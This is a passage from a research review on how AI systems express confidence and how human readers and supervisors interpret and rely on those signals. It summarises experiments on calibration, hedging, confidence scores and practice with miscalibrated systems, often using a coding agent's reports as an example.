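The readers accepted 76% of the wrong answers before the model was trained and 41% afterwards, while their acceptance of right answers barely changed. Part of the improvement may have come from the model declining to answer more often, since in the automated tests it declined about 25% of questions, up from 1%. The training also changed the model's tone when it was confident. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale for answering December with 100% confidence.

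The ranking assumes that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. This suits a supervisor who can check answers easily and for whom errors are serious, but a supervisor willing to accept less certain answers might want a less cautious model. Also, if readers only accept or reject an answer, their decisions can't show whether they thought it had a 70% or a 95% chance of being right.

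Band, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid both limitations in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* by asking readers for probabilities. They call a model calibrated if people who read its text go on to make calibrated forecasts. Suppose doctors read a model's notes and then estimate the chance of each possible diagnosis. The notes are calibrated for those doctors if the diagnoses they put at 70% prove right 70% of the time. A model that uses "very likely" for 92% is therefore miscalibrated for readers who take it to mean 75%, even if the 92% was accurate.

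Training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged them into one summary that gave each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, the summary might give that band a 90% chance. The original model learned to imitate these summaries. In the second stage, an artificial reader used the model's text to forecast the answer to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer, which is about −0.5 for a probability of 60% and −2.3 for 10%.

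The logarithmic score is safe in this setting because it depends on the probability the reader assigns to the right answer. The model can't raise its score by giving an answer it rates as almost certainly wrong, as it could under Damani and colleagues' scheme.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions and tested it with human and simulated readers. People made substantially better calibrated forecasts from its paragraphs than from those of a version trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, but the researchers tested those only with simulated readers. The researchers told all readers to ignore what they already knew, whereas an overseer who knows the codebase should use that knowledge.

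The definition also makes calibration depend on the reader. Because people interpret the same phrase differently, text that is calibrated for one supervisor may mislead another. Numbers reduce this problem, and rewarding a model for the accuracy of its reader's forecasts creates an incentive to use them. In a sample biography of a racing-car designer, the trained model gave percentages for some claims but also wrote "I believe" and "I am uncertain".

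An easier option is to rewrite a model's hedges after it has produced them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a list of phrases and confidence values to do this, but AI systems both wrote the phrases and scored them. Since models tend to give phrases higher numbers than people do, text rewritten from such a list could convey slightly lower probabilities than intended. Using scores from human readers instead would avoid this.

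### What readers take from silence

A model can mislead people without expressing any confidence. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people saw only the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it. They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that opened by expressing certainty. They apparently took the lack of a hedge as a sign that the model was sure.

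Models also leave out the reasons for doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* includes questions that don't make clear what they refer to, so a model has to guess. Of 471 attempted answers to such questions, only 27 stated an assumption or noted that something was missing, and 52% of the answers were wrong.

A coding agent could leave out similar details when it reports on finished work, and this can do harm even if its reports are calibrated on average. Suppose the agent can run every test on 80% of its changes, and 95% of these are safe. On the other 20%, a missing file prevents it from running some of the tests, and only 60% of these are safe. Overall, 88% of the changes are safe. If the agent reports "88% likely to be safe" every time, its reports are calibrated, and a supervisor with the road-gritter's threshold of 87.5% will accept every change.

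Suppose a check counts as a loss of 10 and an uncaught error as a loss of 80. Accepting a change from the second group without checking it then loses 32 on average, so the supervisor should check it. A report of 60% would be enough to prompt that check, and if the report also included the name of the missing file, the engineer would know where to start.

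## What do people think an AI's confidence score says?

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a drug's side effects and puts "85% confident" under the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed mock-ups like this to eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools at least weekly, and asked them what the figure meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings during their interview.

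Eight interviews are enough to show that these readings exist, but too few to show how common they are. One mock-up also attributed the rating to the quality of the AI's sources, which may have prompted some people to mention sources. Still, none of the readings is foolish, and the IPCC itself uses "confidence" in yet another sense, for the quality and consistency of the evidence.

### How much each reader would check

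Suppose the coding agent sends its supervisor a 20-statement report on the login service, marked "85% confident". The 85% is the agent's estimate of the chance that the whole report is right. As in the first login example, a check counts as a loss of 10 and an uncaught error as a loss of 200. Accepting the report unchecked would lose 0.15 × 200 = 30 on average, so the supervisor should check it.

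| Supervisor reads "85% confident" as | Supervisor expects | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the report is right | A 15% chance of an error somewhere | Checks the report |
| The share of the report that is right | Three wrong statements out of 20 | Looks for errors until three turn up |
| How closely the report matches its source | Three statements that depart from the source | Compares the report with the source, but may not ask whether the source is right |
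| Proof that the agent has checked | No errors | Accepts the report |

A supervisor who takes the score as proof of checking loses 20 more on average than one who checks. Reading the score as the share of statements that are correct can cause the opposite mistake. If an uncaught error cost only 50, accepting the report would lose 7.50 on average and a check wouldn't be worthwhile, but a supervisor who felt sure that three statements were wrong would order a check anyway.

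Warren and colleagues also expect people to check less if they think the AI has already verified its answer, but they did not test this. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured checking in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, where they gave 192 American graduates eight medical questions each, with an AI answer, links and a search panel. Some people saw no uncertainty figures, while others saw one figure for the whole answer, one for each step of the reasoning, or one for each word.

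A single confidence score for the whole answer did not significantly change how often people clicked links or searched the web. With a score for each step, the rate of clicking links fell from 56% to 32%, and the rate of searching from 34% to 25%. The paper's breakdown of the same clicks gives lower rates, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. One person who saw the step scores didn't verify the answers because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". This resembles the belief that the AI has already checked its answer. However, the researchers did not ask what people thought the scores meant, and people who saw the step scores were less confident in their own answers than people who saw none, which would be odd if they had taken the scores as proof of checking.

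### Other percentages with several meanings

People often mistake the probability of an event for the proportion of time or area it will affect. For *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that rain follows on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like today's. New York was the only city where a majority chose this meaning. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain in 30% of the area. Like the forecast, an AI's report that it is "85% confident" doesn't specify what the number is a percentage of.

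Some AI products do report a share. Turnitin's software looks for AI-written text in students' work, and Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines its percentage as the amount of text in a submission that an AI model likely wrote. But *Canvas*, a University of Wisconsin–Superior guide for instructors, says that a higher score means the submission is more likely to have come from AI, which makes the score sound like the chance that AI wrote it.

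The guide's description of the calculation shows how the two get mixed. The software estimates how likely it is that AI wrote each segment of the text, and the instructor sees the average. An essay with five segments at 100% and five at 0% would score 50%, as would an essay with all ten at 50%. In the first case the software has found what looks like clear evidence of AI writing in half the essay, and in the second it has found no clear evidence either way for any segment.

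Specialists also disagree about what "confidence" means. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* cites work by Harrington in which radiologists gave ten different definitions of "high confidence", including a good-quality image, an obvious finding, a familiar finding, and trust in their own judgment.

### A score on a single answer

Warren and colleagues then tested confidence scores on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation on a phone for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot gave a right or wrong answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug.

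Some screenshots had no cue about reliability, and some had only source icons. The rest showed high or low confidence in one of four ways: a label under the answer, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence suggesting that the sources agreed or disagreed. People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The table covers everyone who saw a high or low confidence cue.

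| What people saw | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| High-confidence cue | 3.77 |
| Low-confidence cue | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

The cue moved the average rating by 0.15 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Whether the answer was right made about as much difference. The effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly among the four kinds of cue, so even 85% and 30% seem to have given people similar impressions.

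The rating scale may have hidden part of the effect. It ran from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate", with "partially accurate" in the middle, so it measured how much of the answer people thought was right. Someone who gave the physics answer a 30% chance of being right had no obvious rating to choose. The wrong answer about the snake plant recommended daily watering and direct sunlight but gave the right temperature, so "partially accurate" described it fairly.

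The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again, also on a five-point scale. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 with high-confidence cues and 0.41 with low-confidence ones. The effect of the cue also depended on whether the answer was right, and Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors reduce trust the most. But people generally trusted the high-confidence answers more to begin with, so even after a bigger fall, they may not have ended up with less trust than people who saw an unsure chatbot make the same mistake.

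The participants judged a static screenshot and made no decision that depended on it, so they had little reason to study the score. The experiment also ran in June 2025, and people have since had another year and a half to get used to AI systems. In the researchers' May 2025 survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about medical advice. Yet asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

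### The calibration and discrimination gaps

When an answer has no confidence score, readers have to judge its reliability from the text. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this in experiments with 301 Americans. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers from one model and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which participants never saw.

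The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. To calculate the error, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |average estimate − share right|

Here n is the number of answers in a band and N is the total. Suppose a reader gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 40 answers a 60% chance. If 42 of the first group (70%) and 24 of the second (60%) are right, the reader's estimates differ from the actual rates by 20 points and 0 points. Weighting each difference by n/N gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12 points.

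The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability by how often a right answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one. Suppose a reader puts two right answers at 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones at 80% and 60%. The right answer has the higher estimate in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the reader scores 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

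| Measure and model | Model's own probability | People, default explanation | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Right ranked above wrong, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| Right ranked above wrong, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
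| Right ranked above wrong, GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 69% |

With the models' default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap was 14 to 19 points for all three models. The calibration gap was only 2 points for GPT-4o, but about 16 for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

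The choice of questions probably exaggerated the overestimation. The researchers wanted a roughly even spread of high and low model confidence, so they included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who gave every answer an 85% chance of being right would have been calibrated on the larger sample and 22 points too confident in the experiment. People's poor discrimination is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because it doesn't depend on whether their estimates are too high overall.

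Closing the discrimination gap would still leave readers with an imperfect signal. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews models' confidence signals on factual questions and finds that they typically rank a right answer above a wrong one 70–85% of the time. In a simulation with a signal that did so 71% of the time, a model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

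The signal may be even weaker if a developer displays the confidence a model states. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, probabilities taken from the output of four models ranked right answers above wrong ones 62–80% of the time, while the models' stated confidence did so only 51–68% of the time. Readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues scored about 60% from the default explanations alone, so a stated score might not help them much even if they read it perfectly. This comparison is loose because the models and questions differed.

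### What changed people's estimates

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues asked the models to begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The answers then gave a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident.

They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none. These figures are low partly because the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. A coding agent that writes longer reports may therefore seem more reliable without being right more often.

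The researchers showed each question with every wording, whatever the model's confidence was. They then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match that confidence. UC Irvine (2025), in its summary of the research, describes the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence, but the researchers made that link only through this later selection. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for probabilities up to 65%, "sure" above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between. The matching closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap (results are in the last column of the table above).

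The researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on these same estimates, so the improvement looks larger than it would with new readers. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, people ranked right answers above wrong ones 65% of the time, compared with 69% at the chosen cutoffs, and their calibration error was 20 points, compared with 15. Both averages were still better than the results with default explanations.

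The instruction to sound unsure also changed the content of the explanations. One short explanation opened with doubts about the right answer and ended with a recommendation for a wrong one. People may have responded to these arguments as well as to the opening words. Improvements were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure. However, matched wording did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate.

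### Why wording seemed to matter more than labels

Steyvers and colleagues describe a strong influence of wording, while Warren and colleagues found only a small effect of confidence cues. Part of the contrast comes from how they report their results. Steyvers and colleagues' statistics give strong evidence that wording had an effect, but not that the effect was large. Warren and colleagues had thousands of participants, so they also have strong evidence of an effect, though a small one.

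Repetition probably explains much of the remaining difference. Steyvers and colleagues' participants read 40 answers each and could compare "I am sure" with "I am not sure". Warren and colleagues' participants saw one answer, so they had nothing to compare 85% or "low confidence" with. The width of a range likewise mattered little to people who saw only one range.

The tasks also differed. Most people couldn't answer the exam questions themselves, so they had little to go on except the model's text. They estimated the chance that an answer was right, which is what "I am sure" expresses. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people could judge the plant advice from their own experience, and the rating scale was better suited to reporting a share than a chance.

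Placement is a less convincing explanation. Steyvers and colleagues' "I am not sure" came at the start of an answer, and the explanation often repeated the doubt, whereas the labels and percentages came below an answer people had already read. But Warren and colleagues also tested wording inside the answer, and it had no clear advantage over the labels. That wording was not a close match for Steyvers and colleagues' version, because it was about whether sources agreed rather than whether the model was sure, and the low-confidence version came at the end.

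A supervisor who reads dozens of reports from the same agent is more like Steyvers and colleagues' participants than those in the screenshot experiment. Confidence scores may therefore influence supervisors more than the screenshot experiment suggests, particularly if the scores vary between reports.

### Explaining the number

Warren and colleagues suggest telling users what a score represents and how the system calculated it. In radiology, one mammogram system gives scores from 1 to 10 and another gives percentages. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is a score enough?* that most such scores have "no inherent interpretation", so two radiologists can read the same score differently. They propose that each hospital run the system on its own past cases and print the resulting error rates beside the score.

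In their example, a system gives scans scores from 0 to 1. Cancer is present in 2% of the scans that score 0.2 or higher and in 0.24% of those that score below 0.2. A radiologist who took a score of 0.2 to mean a 20% chance of cancer would overestimate the risk at least tenfold, because the 2% rate also includes all the scans with higher scores.

Bernstein and colleagues have not tested the idea, but a company could easily adapt it for a coding agent. Instead of "85% confident", a report could include the line "Engineers checked 100 earlier reports with this score and found no errors in 85 of them." The supervisor could then see that the figure counts whole reports, not statements within a report, and that nobody has checked this one yet.

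## Does showing an AI's uncertainty lead people to better decisions?

Suppose a company adds confidence scores to its coding agent's reports, and its supervisors then accept 75% of the agent's changes instead of 85%. They may have learned to reject faulty changes, or they may have become more suspicious of every change. Either would lower the acceptance rate, so an experiment has to record which changes people accept.

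### How to measure reliance

People can agree with an AI without relying on it. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people answered yes-or-no medical questions, and those who never saw the AI's answers still matched them 58% of the time. Many experiments therefore ask for a person's own answer first, then show the AI's answer and let the person switch. The most informative cases are those where either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

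| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person correctly relied on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person correctly relied on their own judgment |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Raees and Papangelis give a longer version of this table, which includes cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates in 2023 that summarize the four cases, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. In words, they are:

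relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose a supervisor starts out wrong about 20 changes that the agent judges correctly, and switches to the agent's judgment on 15 of them. The relative AI reliance is 75%. If the supervisor also starts out right about 10 changes that the agent misjudges, and sticks with that judgment on six, the relative self-reliance is 60%. A display that only makes people more trusting will raise the first rate and lower the second.

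Both rates measure decisions by how they turned out, as do the usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance. Guo and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This comparison also shows where the person's losses come from.

Suppose the supervisor and the agent disagree about whether each of 100 changes is safe, so exactly one of them is right each time. The agent is highly confident about 50 of the changes and right about 45 of those. It is less confident about the other 50 and right about only 15. An ideal decision-maker would follow the agent in the first group and the supervisor in the second, and get 45 + 35 = 80 right. This supervisor instead follows the agent 70% of the time in both groups and gets 54 right, fewer than the 60 they would get by always following it.

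Guo and colleagues split this shortfall of 26 into a reliance loss and a discrimination loss. If the ideal decision-maker also had to follow the agent 70 times, it would choose the 50 high-confidence cases and 20 of the others, and get 72 right. The reliance loss is the 8 right answers (80 − 72) the supervisor loses by following the agent too often. The discrimination loss is the other 18 (72 − 54), lost by following it in the wrong cases.

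In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their scores. The researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues later found that the participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more, so a display that only made them more cautious would have helped little.

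A display can also raise accuracy without helping people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points but had no measurable effect on this ability.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim and colleagues ran the best-known test of hedged AI answers. They asked 404 American online workers eight medical questions that few lay people could answer, and let them search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw no hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me"), and in the third, half began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to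 be wrong than any other.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 2.1 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.1 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 2.0 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 1.6 |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") raised accuracy by 9 points. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") raised it by 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better.

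An exploratory breakdown of people's accuracy gives a better idea of what the hedges did.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
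| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

The impersonal hedges seem to have affected only the answers they were attached to. Wrong answers without a hedge misled people in the impersonal group as often as they misled people who saw no hedges. People in the first-person group did better on wrong answers even when these had no hedge. "I'm not sure" may have made them warier of the whole system, and they were also less willing to use it in future.

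Whether a hedge helps depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Let p be that probability. An impersonal hedge raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 points on right ones, so it helps on average when

(1 − p) × 15.2 > p × 11.7,

or when p is below about 57%. For first-person hedges, the same calculation gives about 74%. These thresholds are rough, and they treat both kinds of mistake as equally serious. But if they are even approximately right, a developer who hedges every answer from a fairly accurate model will make its users less accurate.

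The group without the AI did best partly because the AI was wrong half the time. Seeing its unhedged answers raised people's accuracy by about 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 32 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, its answers would help on balance once it was right more than about 75% of the time.

Much of the harm probably came from people searching less. People without the AI reported using their own web search for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged answers. Hedges brought back some of this checking. People in the first-person group reported doing their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. People in the impersonal group spent about 23 seconds longer on a hedged answer.

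### The same hedge in another language

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, 2025) tested whether hedges work equally well outside English. They recruited 45 speakers each of English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Participants saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their languages. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

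French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones, but the Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so people may take them as politeness rather than doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its confidence expressions were weak ones such as "I think". Readers partly ignored these extra hedges, so a developer who saw only the model's output might overestimate the safety of its Japanese answers.

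Rathi and colleagues then calculated a risk for answers that sound certain:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

| Language | People rely on confident answers | GPT-4o's confident answers that are wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
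| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

For the smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. All the models date from 2024, but the measure would work equally well for newer ones.

Multiplying the two shares assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. This was reasonable in the experiment because people couldn't see the answers, but a supervisor who reads a full report may notice some of the errors. The measure also leaves out how often a model sounds certain, and the cases where people rely on a wrong answer even though the model hedged it. Leaving out those cases matters most in Japanese, where hedges are common and readers discount them.

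The measure also doesn't count right answers that people reject. A supervisor who looked up everything would have an overreliance risk of zero, but the checking would be expensive. A company choosing between displays would therefore also need to know the cost of unnecessary checks.

### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested scores for whole answers, reasoning steps and individual words. They used similar medical questions, and the AI was again right half the time. The step scores came with a diagram showing which arguments supported or opposed the main claim. The word scores appeared as red shading, which was darker where the model's choice of word was less certain.

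| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Word scores significantly increased overall agreement with the AI, but the increase was about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so people trusted the AI more without getting better at telling when it was right. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took.

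Step scores had no clear effect on agreement. As described earlier, people who saw them clicked fewer links and searched the web less, which could mean that they did too little checking or that they saved unnecessary effort. Some evidence supports the second view. People with step scores searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34% of questions) as when it was right (16%), while people without scores showed no significant difference. The scores may have helped people choose which answers to check, although the better-aimed searches did not make people's answers more accurate.

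The scores may have contained too little information. GPT-4o mini, a small model, produced the whole-answer and step scores by rating its own confidence, and the researchers chose not to select answers with good scores. A score can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers and people act on it. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, for example, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve people's own answers.

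Other experiments have had better results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people followed more of the AI's right suggestions and fewer of its wrong ones when they could see its confidence. Questions from the AI also helped them judge when to rely on it, while a display about their own confidence had little effect. In the small skin cancer trial, counts made people respond to the AI's confidence, but the trial did not show that they rejected more of its wrong advice. As with prediction sets, the benefit seems to depend on what a display adds to what people already know.

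### Feedback on past answers

A supervisor who learns how an agent's earlier changes turned out can judge its reports by its record as well as its wording. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps in four experiments. People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right for some people and always wrong for others.

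When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. People couldn't tell from the conversations alone that an assistant had been wrong every time.

The feedback taught people which assistant to trust, but not how to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, with 123 psychology students, those whose assistant had been right four times in a row moved about as far towards its fifth answer when that answer was false as they did on average. Someone who has learned to distrust an assistant will presumably reject some right answers too. In Guo and colleagues' framework, feedback on overall accuracy mainly reduces reliance loss. A supervisor would need separate records of the assistant's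 accuracy at high and low confidence, or on different kinds of task, to reduce discrimination loss.

Feedback also requires someone to find out the right answers. In the login example, a check costs 10 and an uncaught error costs 200, so checking 20 changes to establish the agent's record costs as much as one uncaught error. That is a small expense if the agent makes thousands of similar changes, but the company would have to repeat the checks when it adopts a new model.

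People may also need feedback on their own record. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted. Even supervisors with an accurate view of the agent could make the same mistake if they overrate their own judgment.

### Practice with a miscalibrated system

A supervisor might learn to discount the confidence scores of a consistently overconfident agent. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 online volunteers 50 rounds of practice. In each round, an AI stated which color of moving dots was more numerous and how confident it was. The volunteers judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned whether it was. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the volunteers could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

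| AI's confidence | When the AI was usually right | People's accuracy, first 10 rounds | People's accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, people at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones, so practice made them better at telling the two apart. The experiment took about nine minutes.

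Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If the AI states a confidence q and the person thinks it has a probability v of being right, then

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(q / (1 − q)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. The averages at the start were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. With those values, a person reads 92% as about 91%, 50% as about 65% and 20% as about 41%. If the AI is calibrated, their estimates are much too high when its scores are low, just as readers of climate reports overestimate the probability meant by "very unlikely".

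After each round, the person compares v with what happened, and b and w change in proportion to the error. The change in w also depends on how extreme the AI's score was. Suppose the AI gives a score of 92% and is wrong. If the person's learning rate is 0.2 for both quantities, b falls to 0.42 and w to 0.25, and the person will read the next 92% as about 74%. Actual learning rates varied between people and depended on whether the AI had been right or wrong.

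Practice worked least well when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Among people shown this reversed signal, 44% never learned the pattern well, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. GPT-4o produced a reversed signal on school mathematics problems, where its wording was slightly more confident when its answers were wrong. A developer should correct such a signal before showing it to anyone.

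The other signals were much clearer than the language models' confidence signals described earlier. An ideal observer could have told from the AI's confidence alone whether its answer was correct in 97% of cases. With a weaker signal, supervisors would probably need more than 50 cases to learn from it, and would still make more mistakes afterwards.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to limit overreliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis classify this "cognitive forcing" as helpful. They list showing AI uncertainty among the methods with no effect, though based on a single study. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers, whose habits may differ from those of professional overseers.

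*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent trial with professionals. Seventy American physicians worked on up to six difficult cases based on real patients, with help from a customized version of GPT-4. One group could consult the AI from the start. The other group wrote down their diagnoses and next steps first, then gave these to the AI along with the case and received a comparison of their own assessment with the AI's.

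| Physicians' method | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI from the start | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Own answer before consulting the AI | 75% | Not reported separately |

Answering before using the AI did not improve physicians' final scores. Those who used the AI from the start scored 3 points higher, which was not a significant difference, but they scored significantly higher, by 9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took about one minute longer per case, or a minute and a half when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

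The AI scored slightly higher alone than either group did with its help, so physicians had little to gain from resisting its advice. Having physicians answer first might be more useful with a less accurate system. The procedure may also have made the AI's advice worse. The researchers had told the AI to assess each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore have the AI answer before it sees the supervisor's answer.

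People can also become attached to their first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their initial assessments, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Automation bias, in which wrong AI advice leads people into errors, occurred at a rate of only about 7%. For these specialists, a procedure that strengthens commitment to the first answer could do more harm by leading them to reject good advice than it does good by preventing errors.

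In an earlier experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked online volunteers to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's and people who saw the AI's estimate from the start. Guo and colleagues question this conclusion because the best achievable score also differed between the two groups.

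These results make reliance harder to measure. Researchers can calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance only if people answer once before seeing the AI's advice, and 20 of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked them to. If answering first makes people less willing to switch, those experiments will underestimate how often people accept wrong advice when they see it straight away.

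### Replacing the score with an instruction

A developer can also withhold doubtful output and tell the person to decide alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians, nearly all in hospital medicine, from nine US states. Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients with breathing failure, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination.

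The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that the researchers knew to be wrong and a few correct ones. The table covers only the conditions whose AI scores were in this potentially harmful set.

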